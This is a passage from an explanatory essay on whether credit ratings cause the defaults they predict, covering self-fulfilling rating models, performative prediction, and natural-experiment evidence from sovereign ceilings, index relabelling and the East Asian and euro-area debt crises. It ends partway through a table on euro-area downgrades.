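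Manso argues that an agency should not downgrade a firm just because it fails a stress test like the one Moody's adopted, which assumes that the firm's triggers have gone off. The firm in the refinancing example would fail such a test, because its chance of default is 24% at 12% interest. But the test shows only that the low rating would be accurate if the agency gave it. The high rating would also be accurate, and would lead to fewer defaults. An agency that downgraded every firm that failed the test would choose the worse of two accurate ratings, and the resulting defaults would seem to confirm the test.

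This argument works only if the high rating accounts for the chance that the firm will lose it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the firm's cash range will drop by 2 before it refinances. Its overall risk with the high rating is then 0.95 × 8% + 0.05 × 28%, or 9%, and the high rating is still accurate. If the chance of the drop is 20%, the overall risk is 12%, and only the low rating is accurate. In Manso's model, the agency accounts for this possibility because it considers everything that could happen to the firm's cash flow over the rating period. A stress test can show how much damage a trigger would do, but the agency also needs to estimate how likely the firm is to reach it.

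### When a contract uses two ratings

Large borrowers often have ratings from more than one agency, so their loan contracts must specify which rating counts. Manso cites Wiemann, who checked 50 randomly selected loan contracts from 1993 to 2008 that had rating triggers. The highest rating counted in 22 of them, the lowest in 20, and an average in the other 8.

Suppose two agencies both give the example firm the high rating, and the firm's contract sets its interest rate by the lower rating. If one agency switches to the low rating, the firm has to pay 12%, and its risk rises to 24%. The agency that switched is now accurate and its rival is wrong. Manso assumes that each agency wants to be more accurate than its rival, so each has a reason to switch first, and both end up giving the low rating. Neither can reverse this alone, because a single high rating would not reduce the interest rate.

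If the contract uses the higher rating, the same rivalry helps the firm. When both agencies start with low ratings and one switches to the high rating, the interest rate falls to 4% and the risk to 8%, which makes that agency's rating accurate and its rival's wrong. So when either rating would be accurate if the firm received it, the wording of the contract can determine which one the firm gets.

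Some debts depend on both agencies' ratings without any explicit rule, for instance when lenders check both before renewing a short-term loan. Manso finds that if one tough agency is then enough to push the firm into immediate default, only the tough equilibrium remains. He concludes that more competition between agencies can lead to more defaults, although regulators often see competition as a way to improve the quality of ratings. But this result assumes that agencies consider only the firm's current condition. Manso notes that patient agencies, which take their past dealings into account, could sustain any of the equilibria.

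### Ratings that coordinate investors

A borrower can face two possible outcomes even if no contract mentions its rating, because lenders' expectations can be self-fulfilling too. Boot, Milbourn and Schmeits (2006) argue in *Credit ratings as coordination mechanisms* that ratings are useful in this situation because they give lenders a common expectation. An earlier version by Boot and Milbourn (2002) explains how.

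In a simplified example with invented numbers, a firm borrows 100 and chooses between two projects. The safe project pays 142 for certain. The risky one has an 80% chance of paying 150 and otherwise pays nothing. Lenders cannot see which project the firm chooses, and they only need to break even.

If lenders expect the safe project, they ask for 100 back. The firm then keeps 42 from the safe project and an average of 40 from the risky one, so it chooses the safe one, as the lenders expected. If lenders expect the risky project, they ask for 125, to make up for the 20% chance of getting nothing. The firm then keeps 17 from the safe project and an average of 20 from the risky one, so it chooses the risky one, again as the lenders expected.

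Suppose some of the lenders are pension funds whose rules allow them to lend only to firms that the agency has rated safe. If the firm gets that rating, the pension funds lend at the safe rate, while the other lenders may still expect the risky project. When the pension funds provide 60% of the money, the firm owes 110 in total, and the two projects are equally attractive to it. If they provide more than 60%, the firm will choose the safe project whatever the other lenders expect. The other lenders can work this out, so they also lend at the safe rate. The rating improves the outcome without giving lenders any new information about the firm. It has this effect because of the pension funds' rules, which can also make a downgrade very damaging.

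The firm also has to believe it will lose the rating if it takes too much risk. Boot and Milbourn think agencies enforce this through the credit watch, a public notice that a rating is under review. During the review, the agency asks the firm's managers how they will deal with the problem, and often sets targets and deadlines. For example, when Moody's downgraded the telecoms companies KPN and France Telecom in 2000, it gave them 12 to 18 months to bring their debts into line with their new ratings.

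Moody's records from 1982 to 2004 give this idea some support. *The economic function of credit rating agencies* finds that reviews seem to have worked as an unwritten contract that discouraged weaker borrowers from taking more risk. For strong borrowers, reviews mainly helped the agency provide better information.

Boot and Milbourn see limits to this role. A firm that doesn't need new money has little reason to keep its promises to the agency. The agency may also be unable to coordinate investors whose beliefs are very far apart, and beliefs tend to diverge this much in uncertain times, when coordination would be most valuable.

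### Should the borrower pay the agency?

Boot and Milbourn assume that the agency wants the better outcome. Manso proposes giving it that motive by having the firm pay it a small fee for as long as the firm avoids default. The agency would still put accuracy first, because its reputation is worth more than any one firm's fees. But when two ratings are equally accurate, it would choose the one that helps the firm survive. In the refinancing example, it would give the high rating when that leads to a risk of 8%, and withdraw it when the lower cash range raises the risk to 12%. Manso considers this close to how the industry already works, since borrowers pay for most ratings.

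However, an agency might keep the high rating at 12% to please a paying client, and some evidence suggests that agencies do favour such clients. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, find that agencies are slower and less likely to downgrade companies whose borrowing costs would rise as a result. Kraft (2015), in *Do rating agencies cater?*, studied the adjustments Moody's makes to companies' figures, such as adding debts kept off the balance sheet. The adjustments were more favourable for companies whose loans had interest rates tied to their ratings, though less so where Moody's had more of its reputation at stake.

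Reluctance to downgrade does not prove that ratings are inflated, because the agency in Manso's model would also hold back whenever the higher rating was still accurate. But Herpfer and Maturana find that this reluctance is stronger for the agencies' most profitable clients. How much a client pays does not affect whether its rating is accurate, so fees seem to influence ratings beyond the choice between accurate ones.

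Another objection is that favouring borrowers may not help them. *An Equilibrium Theory of Credit Rating* (Holden, Natvik and Vigier, 2014) models a firm whose creditors each decide whether to renew a short-term loan or withdraw their money. The firm survives if it has enough cash to cover the withdrawals. Creditors have only rough private estimates of that cash, so they also look at the rating, and they know if the agency is biased.

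Suppose an unbiased agency would give bad ratings to the weakest 50 of 100 firms, while an agency that favours borrowers gives them only to the weakest 10. A good rating from the biased agency means only that a firm is not among the 10 weakest, so it reassures few creditors. A bad rating means that the firm is among the 10 weakest, so creditors rush to withdraw their money. Holden and colleagues prove that once the bias is large enough for ratings to affect creditors, the ratings increase defaults overall. An agency biased towards bad ratings has the opposite effect.

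Manso and Holden et al. reach different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about lenders. In Manso's model, lenders follow a contract that sets the same interest rate for a BBB rating however generous the agency becomes. In Holden et al.'s model, creditors take the agency's generosity into account when they interpret a BBB rating. A generous agency can therefore avoid setting off a contract trigger, but will find it harder to reassure creditors who are free to leave.

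Lenders can also allow for the bias when they write the contract. Herpfer and Maturana find that banks that make rating-based loans charge for the agencies' conflict of interest. Investors who buy the loans from those banks allow for it less, so the assumption that lenders fully understand the agency's incentives is not true of every lender.

Preventing a default is also not always desirable. In Goldstein and Huang's model, creditors know that an agency inflates ratings, but a high rating is still informative because the agency will not give one to the weakest firms. The high rating makes borrowing cheaper. Some firms then move to safer investments because they have more to lose. Others should have closed, and would have without the rating, but instead use the cheap money for a long-shot gamble. The overall effect can be good or bad, and is more likely to be bad if the gamble has a large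 possible payoff. Manso similarly accepts that the tough equilibrium might sometimes be better if shareholders could change how the firm invests.

### Stable and optimal predictions

Machine-learning researchers distinguish between a prediction that fits the data it produces and the prediction with the lowest possible error. Write *E(a, b)* for the average error of model *a* on the data that result when people act on model *b*. *Performative Prediction* defines two properties:

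- A model *s* is performatively stable if *E(s, s) ≤ E(a, s)* for every model *a*. Once people have acted on *s*, no other model fits the resulting data better.
- A model *o* is performatively optimal if *E(o, o) ≤ E(a, a)* for every model *a*. No other model would have a lower error on the data that it would itself produce.

Suppose the agency in the refinancing example publishes a percentage chance of default instead of a grade, and lenders charge 4% interest if the score is below 10% and 12% interest otherwise. A score of 24% is stable because 24% of such firms then default, and no other number would fit those defaults better. A score of 8% is stable for the same reason. If we measure error as the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (counting a default as 1 and repayment as 0), the error is 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.182 at a score of 24%, and 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.074 at a score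 of 8%. Only the score of 8% is optimal, because its error is lower. The score of 24% also causes three times as many defaults.

Like the lender whose records matched its score of 15%, the agency could not find the better score in its records, and retraining the model on them would give 24% again. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable predictions to echo chambers, because people never see data that contradict what they already believe. To learn that 8% was possible, someone would have to give some of the firms a lower score and see what happened. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that a model's stability is easy to check with the data it produces, but checking whether it is optimal requires knowing how every other model would perform if people acted on it.

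Retraining works better when people respond to scores gradually. *Performative Prediction* proves that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model from any starting point if the data change only a little when the model changes and the measure of error is well behaved. The weaker the response, the closer the stable model must be to the optimal one. For example, if the lender whose default rate was *R(p) = 0.06 + 0.6p* starts with a score of 6%, it sees defaults of 9.6%, then 11.8% after updating its score, and gets closer to 15% with every round. The result doesn't apply when outcomes jump at a threshold. In the refinancing example, an agency that starts at 9% will settle at 8%, while one that starts at 11% will settle at 24%.

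An optimal model may be unstable and even miscalibrated. *Performative Prediction* illustrates this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the score. Suppose the chance of heads is 60%, plus a fifth of the amount by which the score exceeds 50%. A score of 62.5% is stable, because the coin then comes up heads 62.5% of the time. A score of 66.7% is too high, since only 63.3% of tosses come up heads, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.2333 instead of 0.2344) because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

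Reducing error this way can be destructive in credit. Suppose lenders charged low-rated firms 55% interest instead of 12%. The example firm would then owe 155, which is more than it could ever have, so it would be certain to default. A score of 100% would be performatively optimal, because its error would be zero, compared with 0.074 for the score of 8%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, which means that the predictor reduces its error by changing the world rather than by learning to describe it better.

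A credit rating agency could steer a borrower toward default without wanting to do harm. *Equilibrium Rating and Debt Crises* (Holden, Natvik and Vigier, 2016) models an agency that rates a government and cares only about being right. When creditors badly need cash, a bad rating leads more of them to withdraw, while a good rating does little to keep them. The bad rating is then more likely to come true, so the agency gives it more often than an observer with the same information, but no influence, would think justified. An agency that also cared about the harm from defaults would have a reason to give bad ratings less often.

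## How much harm does a rating do beyond the bad news behind it?

Companies usually pay more to borrow and invest less after a downgrade, but the bad news behind the downgrade could explain both. Suppose a company loses its biggest customer, a rating agency downgrades it a week later, and its bond yield rises from 5% to 7% over the month. Nobody can tell from the bond's price whether lenders added 1.8 points for the lost customer and 0.2 for the downgrade, or the other way round.

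Looking at the yield on the day of the downgrade helps only a little. If the yield jumps that day, the agency may have told investors something they would soon have learned anyway. If it rises earlier, investors may have been reacting to the lost customer or anticipating the downgrade.

Studies of governments also struggle to separate the effect of a rating from the bad news behind it. Kladakis and Skouralis (2025), in *Sovereign credit rating downgrades and Growth-at-Risk*, find that economic growth over the year after a downgrade is 1.11 percentage points lower on average. At the 5th percentile, the level that growth falls below only one time in twenty, it is 2.95 points lower. But agencies downgrade governments whose economies they expect to weaken, so some of the lower growth is what they correctly predicted. Kladakis and Skouralis also find a weaker link between downgrades and growth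 in countries that had adopted the financial reforms that followed the 2008 crisis. Those reforms partly aimed to reduce reliance on ratings, so the weaker link hints that the ratings themselves did some damage, though the reforms may also have protected economies in other ways.

Researchers try to separate the effect of a rating from that of the news behind it by looking for natural experiments, in which ratings, or how investors use them, change for reasons unrelated to the borrower.

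### Companies at the sovereign ceiling

Agencies seldom rate a company above its home government, a practice known as the sovereign ceiling. *Sovereign Risk Ceilings* (2026), from CCSI, a research centre at Columbia University, traces the practice to the 1980s and 1990s, when government defaults in emerging markets often came with much wider economic damage. A government in trouble may, for example, stop companies from buying the foreign currency they need to repay foreign lenders.

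The agencies began to allow exceptions to the ceiling in 1997, and a government's rating now strongly influences company ratings but no longer strictly limits them. *Sovereign Ceilings "Lite"?* (Borensztein, Cowan and Valenzuela, 2013) finds that this influence is stronger in emerging economies, and for companies that earn their income at home in local currency. However, CCSI considers that a government's rating still in effect caps the ratings of domestic borrowers.

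Because of the ceiling, a government's downgrade affects some companies' ratings much more than others. Suppose an agency cuts a government from A to A-. A local company rated A is now a notch above its government, so the agency will probably cut the company's rating too, even if its business hasn't changed. A company rated BBB+ is still below the ceiling and can keep its rating.

In *The Real Effects of Credit Ratings*, Almeida, Cunha and colleagues (2017) used this difference to measure what a downgrade does. They found 73 companies that were rated at or above their government just before the government's rating fell by a notch or more. They compared each with a similar company in the same country and year that was rated below the government. They matched the companies on size, past investment, market value relative to assets, cash flow, cash holdings, debt, foreign sales, state ownership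 and dependence on government spending. The data covered non-financial companies in 80 countries from 1990 to 2013, according to Gillum's (2017) digest of the paper for the CFA Institute.

In the year of the downgrade, investment at the companies at the ceiling fell from 26.6% to 17.7% of their capital, a drop of 8.9 points. At the matched companies it fell by 2.6 points, a difference of 6.4 points (the figures are rounded). Adjusting for the remaining differences between the groups raised the estimate to 8.9 points, which is the same as the unadjusted drop by coincidence. So the downgrade seems to have reduced these companies' investment by between a quarter and a third of its usual level.

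Their new borrowing, net of repayments, also fell by 5.1 percentage points, from 7.5% to 2.4% of assets, compared with a fall of 2.3 points at the matched companies. Yields on their bonds rose by 0.34 percentage points more than the matched companies' yields within three months, and by 0.61 points more within six. The evidence is statistically weaker for borrowing than for investment.

A recession cannot easily explain these results, because both groups were in the same country in the same year. The companies at the ceiling also had better credit, so a recession should have hurt them less. Gillum also reports that when a government was in financial difficulty but kept its rating, the two groups did not differ in investment, borrowing or borrowing costs.

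But the matching could only use what the researchers could measure. Companies at the ceiling might depend on the government in ways that don't appear in their accounts, such as an informal promise of help in a crisis. The check on governments that kept their ratings makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because agencies tend to downgrade the governments with the worst difficulties. The main comparison also didn't match companies by industry, because small countries have too few companies, although a smaller sample matched by industry gave similar results. The comparison group contained only 53 different companies, so a few unusual ones could have affected the result.

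The ceiling may be accurate, because the strongest companies may really become riskier when their government weakens. That could explain why agencies downgrade only the strong company, but not why its yield rises by more than a weak company's. Suppose a government's default would ruin every company in the country, and the chance of that default rises from 1% to 3%. If a strong company has a 1% chance of failing for its own reasons, its total risk rises from about 2% to about 4%. If a weak company has a 10% chance, its total risk rises from about 11% to about 13%. The strong company's risk has doubled, so it may deserve a downgrade, while the weak company's grade need hardly change. But both risks have risen by about 2 points, so lenders should raise both yields by similar amounts.

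The size of the effect probably depends on market conditions. Most of the downgrades came after the Asian and Russian crises of the late 1990s, the end of the internet boom or the crisis of 2007 to 2009, when companies could not easily replace loans by selling shares or borrowing abroad. In calmer markets, a downgrade might matter less. The study also measures the gap between the downgraded companies and the matched ones, so if investors moved money from the first group to the second, total investment in the country fell by less than the gap suggests.

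Later studies used the ceiling to look at how managers respond to a government's downgrade. *Taking a Big Bath upon a Sovereign Downgrade* compares companies at or just above the ceiling with those just below it, and finds that managers of companies at the ceiling used accounting choices to lower reported earnings by around 1.3% to 1.7%. Reported profits may therefore exaggerate the harm from a downgrade. Bond yields are a better measure because managers do not set them. Wang and Xie, in *Credit Ratings and Corporate Information Production*, find that companies at the ceiling produce more information after the downgrade, especially if they rely heavily on outside finance. Boumparis, Florackis and Sainani (2023), using data on 45 countries from 2002 to 2019, find that these companies' environmental, social and governance performance gets worse.

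### Banks that lend less

Banks borrow much of the money they lend, so a bank's downgrade can affect its customers. *Bank Ratings and Lending Supply* (Adelino and Ferreira, 2014) compared banks at the sovereign ceiling with similar banks below it, using data on syndicated loans (large loans that several banks make together) from 1982 to 2012. When a government was downgraded, the ratings of banks at the ceiling fell by 1.5 notches more than those of the other banks. The banks at the ceiling then cut the number of loans they made by about 30% more, and raised the interest margin on their loans by 0.17 to 0.45 percentage points more. The cut in lending seems to have started with the banks' own funding, because they also lost more of their long-term funding and borrowing from other banks.

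Lending could fall because fewer companies in a troubled country want to borrow. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only loans to foreign companies, whose own economies had not suffered the downgrade, and found similar effects. They also found that lending by the two groups of banks did not differ in banking crises where the government kept its rating.

The biggest remaining doubt is about government support. Some banks have high ratings partly because investors expect the government to rescue them. When the government's finances weaken, it is less able to do so, and the bank becomes riskier whether or not an agency changes its rating. Adelino and Ferreira controlled for the value of government support and for the government bonds each bank held. But the test on banking crises can't remove the doubt, because it covers times when the government could still afford a rescue.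 The findings are good evidence that trouble in a government's finances affects bank customers abroad, and somewhat weaker evidence that it does so through ratings.

### Changing the label or its legal status

In 2005, some bonds became "investment grade" in Lehman Brothers' bond indexes without any change in their ratings. Fund managers used these indexes to judge their performance. Lehman had classified bonds by the lower of their Moody's and S&P ratings, but on 24 January it announced that from July it would use the middle rating out of Moody's, S&P and Fitch. A bond with BB+ from S&P and the equivalent of BBB- from the other two would move from junk to investment grade.

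Chen, Lookman and colleagues (2014), in *Rating-Based Investment Practices and Bond Market Segmentation*, studied 57 bonds that changed category under Lehman's labels. By the time of the announcement, their yields had fallen by 0.21 percentage points more than expected, about half the usual gap between BBB- and BB+ bonds, and by July the fall had reached 0.64 points, about the whole gap. Insurers and investment-grade mutual funds bought more of these bonds than usual. Official rules did not refer to Lehman's labels, so the change could not have affected what regulators allowed. Bonds too small to enter the investment-grade index gained about as much as the others, which suggests that buying by funds that copy the index was not the only reason for the gains.

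This is unusually clean evidence that investors respond to a label, because Lehman calculated the label from ratings that everyone could already see. But it comes from one event and 57 bonds, all of which moved up across the most important line on the scale. The effect might be much smaller for a company that drops from A to A-.

In February 2003, the US Securities and Exchange Commission changed the legal status of some existing ratings by certifying those of a Canadian agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS), for use in investment rules. *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (Kisgen and Strahan, 2010) finds that yields then moved towards the level implied by the DBRS rating. Borrowing costs were 0.39 percentage points lower when the DBRS rating was one notch better than the others.

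Kisgen and Strahan find that certification lowered yields mainly for companies that DBRS rated more favourably than its rivals did, as one would expect if a good rating from a certified agency helped investors satisfy a rule. Certification may also have made investors trust DBRS more, which would have affected yields even without any rules. But if trust were the main reason, bad DBRS ratings should have raised yields about as much as good ones lowered them.

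Moody's made a much larger change in April and May 2010, when it moved American local governments to the scale it used for companies and national governments. For decades it had graded them on a separate scale, based on how likely they were to need extraordinary help from a higher level of government to avoid default. According to *The Effect of Credit Ratings on Disclosure*, the move raised the ratings of more than 18,000 public bodies by as much as three notches. Moody's said it had not changed its view of their credit.

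In *The Economic Effects of Public Financing*, Adelino, Cunha and Ferreira (2015) compared upgraded local governments with those whose ratings already fitted the new scale. S&P's ratings of the two groups did not diverge, which suggests that the upgraded places had not become safer. Over the next three years, the upgraded places increased their bond sales by about 22% more than the others, and yields on their new bonds fell by about 0.40 percentage points more. In the first year, their government employment grew by about 6% more, private employment by about 3% more and total wage income by about 10% more. In the paper's 2017 version, Adelino and colleagues estimate that each extra dollar of spending raised local income by $1.90, and that each job cost $20,000 per year.

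The results for yields are more convincing than those for the local economy. Moody's ratings rose on average by only half a notch more in the upgraded places, and a 10% difference in wages within a year is a large response to that. The upgrades were also not random, and in 2010 some places were recovering from the recession faster than others. The two groups had followed similar trends in the previous two years, but they might have diverged even without the upgrades.

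Researchers also disagree about why investors reacted. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Israelsen (2018), in *Credit Ratings and the Cost of Municipal Financing*, conclude that ratings matter to investors apart from any effect of regulation. *Are investors fixated on credit ratings?* replies that Moody's had discussed the purpose of the change as early as 2002, and had published the formula for most bonds before applying it. Investors could have worked out the new ratings themselves, so the paper attributes their reaction to a fixation on the grade. Both explanations are compatible with a new grade changing the cost of borrowing when the borrower's risk has not changed.

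### Do ratings work by informing investors?

On 26 April 1982, Moody's split its main letter grades, so that a company rated A became A1, A2 or A3. Moody's did this for all bonds at once and without warning, so the timing had nothing to do with any one company's news. *The Independent Impact of Credit Rating Changes* (Liu, Seyyed and Smith, 1999) finds a significant change in the yields of bonds that Moody's marked down. *The Information Value of Bond Ratings* (Kliger and Sarig, 2000) finds that when the new grade was worse than investors had expected, the company's debt lost value and its shares gained value, while its total value did not change.

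Investors seem to have learned that the company was riskier than they had thought. Extra risk is bad for lenders, who share in large losses but not in large profits. It can be good for shareholders, who keep the profits and can lose no more than they invested. If the new grade had also made bankruptcy more likely, the company's total value should have fallen, because bankruptcy wastes money. So this test found that the new grade gave investors information, but found no sign that it did additional damage to the company. However, the new grades did not move any company across the investment-grade line, where a rating change is likely to do the most damage.

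Even in 1982, investors may have cared about a finer grade because it put a bond closer to that line, and so closer to being off limits for some funds. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) avoids this problem by studying John Moody's first railroad ratings, from 1909, before any rules or contracts referred to ratings. It compares bonds that Moody graded worse than their yields implied with bonds that had the same grade but for which it was not a bad surprise. The yields of the first group rose by 0.14 to 0.26 percentage points more, or about 3% to 5% of the average yield.

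Moody had based his grades largely on accounts that were already on sale, some of them in his own manuals. Bernstein and colleagues think a single letter made complicated accounts easier to compare. Within months, newspapers were printing tables of bonds with the same grade and different yields, and recommending trades between them. The researchers checked whether unusually low yields tended to rise anyway, and found no such trend before Moody's book came out. Comparing different bonds from the same railroad gave similar results. Railroads with leading bankers on their boards were mostly unaffected, perhaps because investors already trusted them.

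Ratings may also work by coordinating investors, as Boot and Milbourn argued. Bayona, Peia and Vlahu tested this in *Credit Ratings and Investments* (2023), using a laboratory game based on Goldstein and Huang's model of inflated ratings. Participants received a rough private estimate of a firm's finances, and some also saw a rating, before deciding whether to lend to it. A computer played the firm, which could choose a low-risk project if it raised enough money, turned to a high-risk project if it raised less, and defaulted if it could not cover its losses.

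Participants lent more after a good rating and less after a bad one. The ratings strongly changed how many other people participants expected to lend, but did not necessarily make their estimates of the firm's finances more accurate. This supports Boot and Milbourn's theory. Overall, firms chose more low-risk projects and fewer high-risk ones when there were ratings, even though the good ratings were inflated.

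In the game, the researchers controlled everything except the participants' decisions, a level of control that no study of real bonds can have. But they also chose the payoffs. In their model, the agency knew each firm's finances perfectly and never gave a good rating to a firm that was about to default. A real agency makes mistakes, and investors who coordinate on a mistaken rating could do worse than investors with no rating at all.

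### From borrowing costs to defaults

The natural experiments differ in country, period and method, but they agree fairly well about the cost of borrowing.

| Study | What changed | Effect on yields, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almeida and colleagues | Companies at the ceiling lost rating with their government | 0.61 higher after six months |
| Kisgen and Strahan | US rules began to count DBRS ratings | 0.39 lower for each notch by which the DBRS rating was better |
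| Chen and colleagues | Lehman relabelled bonds as investment grade | 0.21 lower by the announcement, 0.64 by the effective date |
| Adelino and colleagues | Moody's moved local governments to a new scale | 0.40 lower on new bonds |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Moody published the first ratings | 0.14 to 0.26 higher after a bad surprise |

Together, these studies are strong evidence that a rating can change a borrower's costs by a few tenths of a percentage point, independently of any change in the borrower's financial health. On $100 million of new debt, an extra 0.61 percentage points costs $610,000 a year. The evidence that downgrades reduce investment is also good, but it comes mainly from the 73 companies at the ceiling.

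A cost of this size would rarely bankrupt a company by itself. The firm in the refinancing example owed 104 at 4% interest and had an 8% chance of default. An extra 0.61 points would raise its debt to 104.61 and its chance of default to 9.2%. The low rating in that example raised the risk to 24% only because it added 8 points to the interest rate. A real company would usually be less exposed, because only part of its debt falls due in any one year.

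Lower investment has an uncertain effect on default. A company that cancels a new factory has more cash to repay its lenders this year, but may earn less in five years' time. The threat of a downgrade can also make companies safer. Since the 2008 crisis, S&P has increasingly published the financial ratios at which it might cut a company's rating, such as a limit on debt relative to annual earnings. *The Determinants and Consequences of Financial Thresholds in Credit Ratings* (Huang, Ozel and Wang, 2025) collected these limits from more than 20,000 reports. Companies tended to stay just within their own limits, and those with tighter limits went on to borrow less and keep more of their shareholders' money in the business. S&P sets tighter limits for weaker companies, which might have cut their debts anyway. But the paper found no similar clustering around the average limits for companies with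 the same rating and industry, so the published limits probably had some influence.

We also can't learn much from these studies about the companies most likely to default. The companies at the sovereign ceiling were among the strongest borrowers in their countries. A weak company with large debts about to fall due, or with triggers like Enron's, could suffer far more from the same downgrade, because lenders might refuse to lend to it at any interest rate.

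Even among strong companies, an effect on defaults would be hard to detect. Suppose that 2% of them would default within a few years without a downgrade, and 4% with one. Among 73 companies, one or two would default without a downgrade and about three with one, a difference that could easily be chance. Researchers would need roughly 1,100 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that doubling.

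## Did downgrades cause the debt crises in East Asia and the euro area?

A government with large debts has to keep borrowing to replace bonds as they fall due, so a downgrade that raises its borrowing costs could in theory push it into default. After the downgrade, investors demand a higher yield, and the extra interest widens the government's deficit, which leads the rating agency to downgrade it again. Critics accused the agencies of setting off such a spiral in East Asia in 1997, and again when Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Spain got into trouble after 2009. *The joint dynamics of sovereign ratings and government bond yields* (El-Shagi and von Schweinitz, 2016) reports that even some leading European politicians worried that American institutions were deliberately trying to hurt the euro.

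### How quickly a higher yield reaches the budget

When yields rise, a government, like a company, pays the higher rate only on new debt. Suppose its debt is 120% of GDP (the country's annual output) and falls due in equal parts over six years, so it refinances 20% of GDP each year. If yields rise by 3 percentage points, its interest bill goes up by 0.6% of GDP in the first year. The increase reaches 3.6% of GDP only if yields stay high until the government has refinanced all its debt.

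| Year | Extra interest if yields stay high (% of GDP) | Extra interest if yields fall back after two years (% of GDP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 1.2 |

The table leaves out the higher cost of new borrowing to cover the deficit. Most governments could absorb an extra 0.6% of GDP, but 3.6% is more than the US government's entire interest bill. That bill was a record 3.4% of GDP in the 2026 fiscal year, according to *U.S. debt is increasingly at the mercy of the market* (Ma, 2026).

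Higher yields take longer to hurt a government whose debt has longer to run. The debt in the example has a little over three years left on average. France's has about 8.5 years left, so Moody's thinks yields would have to stay higher for an extended period to do serious damage (Ma, 2026, *France's latest debt warning describes a country where governance is breaking down*). If France's debt of 119% of GDP fell due in equal yearly amounts, France would refinance about a seventeenth of it each year, and a 3-point rise in yields would cost about 0.2% of GDP in the first year. The true cost would be higher, because France also has short-term debt that it replaces every few months.

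Higher interest can also make the debt itself grow, which economists call a snowball effect. If the government in the example pays 3% on average and the economy also grows by 3% a year in cash terms, its debt stays at 120% of GDP as long as taxes cover all its other spending. If the average interest rate goes up to 6%, its debt rises by about 3.5 percentage points of GDP in a year, even if taxes still cover all other spending.

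None of this applies if investors refuse to lend at any yield the government can afford. The government then runs out of cash when its next large bond falls due, which may be weeks away. A downgrade could cause a crisis quickly by setting off such a panic, but it would take years to cause one through interest costs alone.

A downgrade can also lead to further downgrades without starting a spiral. Suppose each notch adds 0.4 percentage points to the yield, roughly the effect measured in the natural experiments on companies and local governments, and agencies respond to each extra point of yield by cutting the rating by half a notch on average. A one-notch downgrade then leads to another fifth of a notch, which leads to another twenty-fifth, and so on, for a total of 1.25 notches. A spiral would require agencies to cut the rating by at least 2.5 notches for each extra point of yield. But if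 each notch added 6 points to the yield, a cut of a sixth of a notch per point would be enough. A spiral is therefore much more plausible where yields are very sensitive to ratings.

### East Asia, 1997

Ferri, Liu and Stiglitz (1999) argued that the agencies failed to foresee the East Asian crisis and then tried to restore their reputations by cutting ratings too far. In their account, the downgrades drove foreign money out of the region and made the crisis worse. The downgrades also spread to companies, because the sovereign ceiling kept their ratings from exceeding their government's.

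El-Shagi and von Schweinitz list the first downgrades on which this argument rests.

| Country | Date | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thailand | October 1997 | A- to BBB |
| Malaysia | December 1997 | A+ to A |
| Indonesia | December 1997 | BBB to BB+ |

The crisis is usually dated from 2 July 1997, when Thailand stopped defending its currency, the baht. These downgrades came three to five months later, so they cannot have started it. Moody's also appears to have made a smaller cut to Thailand's rating in the spring of 1997, which is not on the list, but traders were already betting heavily against the baht by then.

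The dates are weaker evidence against the claim that Ferri, Liu and Stiglitz actually made, which was that the downgrades accelerated the crisis. Mora (2006) challenged this claim by asking whether the agencies cut ratings too far, and found that ratings were sticky, meaning slow to change. When an agency finally cuts a sticky rating, the cut can look like an overreaction. Suppose a country's finances justify BBB+ before a crisis and BBB- during it, but the agency starts at A because it has ignored earlier warnings. When it moves to BBB-, it cuts the rating by four notches although the country's finances have worsened by only two. The new rating is still correct. The agency would have gone too far only if it had cut the rating to junk, which is anything below BBB-.

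Mora's finding means that the agencies didn't exaggerate the bad news, but a correct downgrade can still do harm, especially if it comes late and all at once. El-Shagi (2010) found that the agencies changed these countries' ratings many times after the first downgrades, and that the last and largest changes came shortly before the crisis ended, or even afterwards. A downgrade made at the end of a crisis can't explain how bad it had already become. This suggests that the agencies mostly followed the markets, although the early downgrades could still have made the crises worse.

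El-Shagi also thought it inconsistent to claim that agencies make obvious mistakes and that most investors follow them anyway. But investors may follow a rating they don't believe, because their own rules require it or because they expect others to sell.

### The case against the agencies in the euro area

On 20 October 2009, a newly elected Greek government announced that its predecessor had understated the budget deficit. Two days later, Fitch cut Greece's rating to A-. More downgrades followed, and by June 2010 the rating was around the lower limit of investment grade. Other euro-area governments and the International Monetary Fund lent Greece money that year. In July 2011, a second rescue package that included losses for private investors led to a final downgrade to CCC-.

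The strongest evidence that ratings helped cause this comes from *Rating Agencies, Self-Fulfilling Prophecy and Multiple Equilibria* (Gärtner and Griesbach, 2017), which estimates two curves. One shows the yield that investors require at each rating. The other shows the rating that agencies give at each yield, after allowing for other economic conditions. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the two curves can create an insolvency threshold.

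| Rating now | Yield that investors require | Rating that agencies give at that yield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAA | 3% | AAA |
| AA | 3.5% | AAA |
| A | 5% | A |
| BBB | 8% | BB |
| BB | 12% | B |
| B | 18% | CCC |

A government rated AA pays so little interest that the agencies eventually upgrade it to AAA, where it stays. A government rated BBB pays 8%, which leads to a downgrade to BB, which raises its yield to 12%, and so on towards default. At A, the yield and the rating match, but this equilibrium is unstable because any small shock will push the government up towards AAA or down towards insolvency. A government that falls below A can't recover without help. Only the good rating lasts here, whereas a firm in the earlier refinancing example could remain at either of two accurate ratings.

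The curves cross twice only if yields rise much faster at low ratings than at high ones, and Gärtner and Griesbach found that they did. The University of St.Gallen's *Rating agencies and the debt crisis* (2012), a press release on an earlier version of the study, covers 25 developed countries from 2009 to 2011. It describes governments rated A or lower as being in extreme danger and warns that an unjustified four-notch downgrade, to A+, could put even an AAA government at risk.

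The press release also compares the size of each country's downgrade with the size that its economy and public finances justified.

| Country | Notches justified | Notches cut |
| --- | --- | --- |
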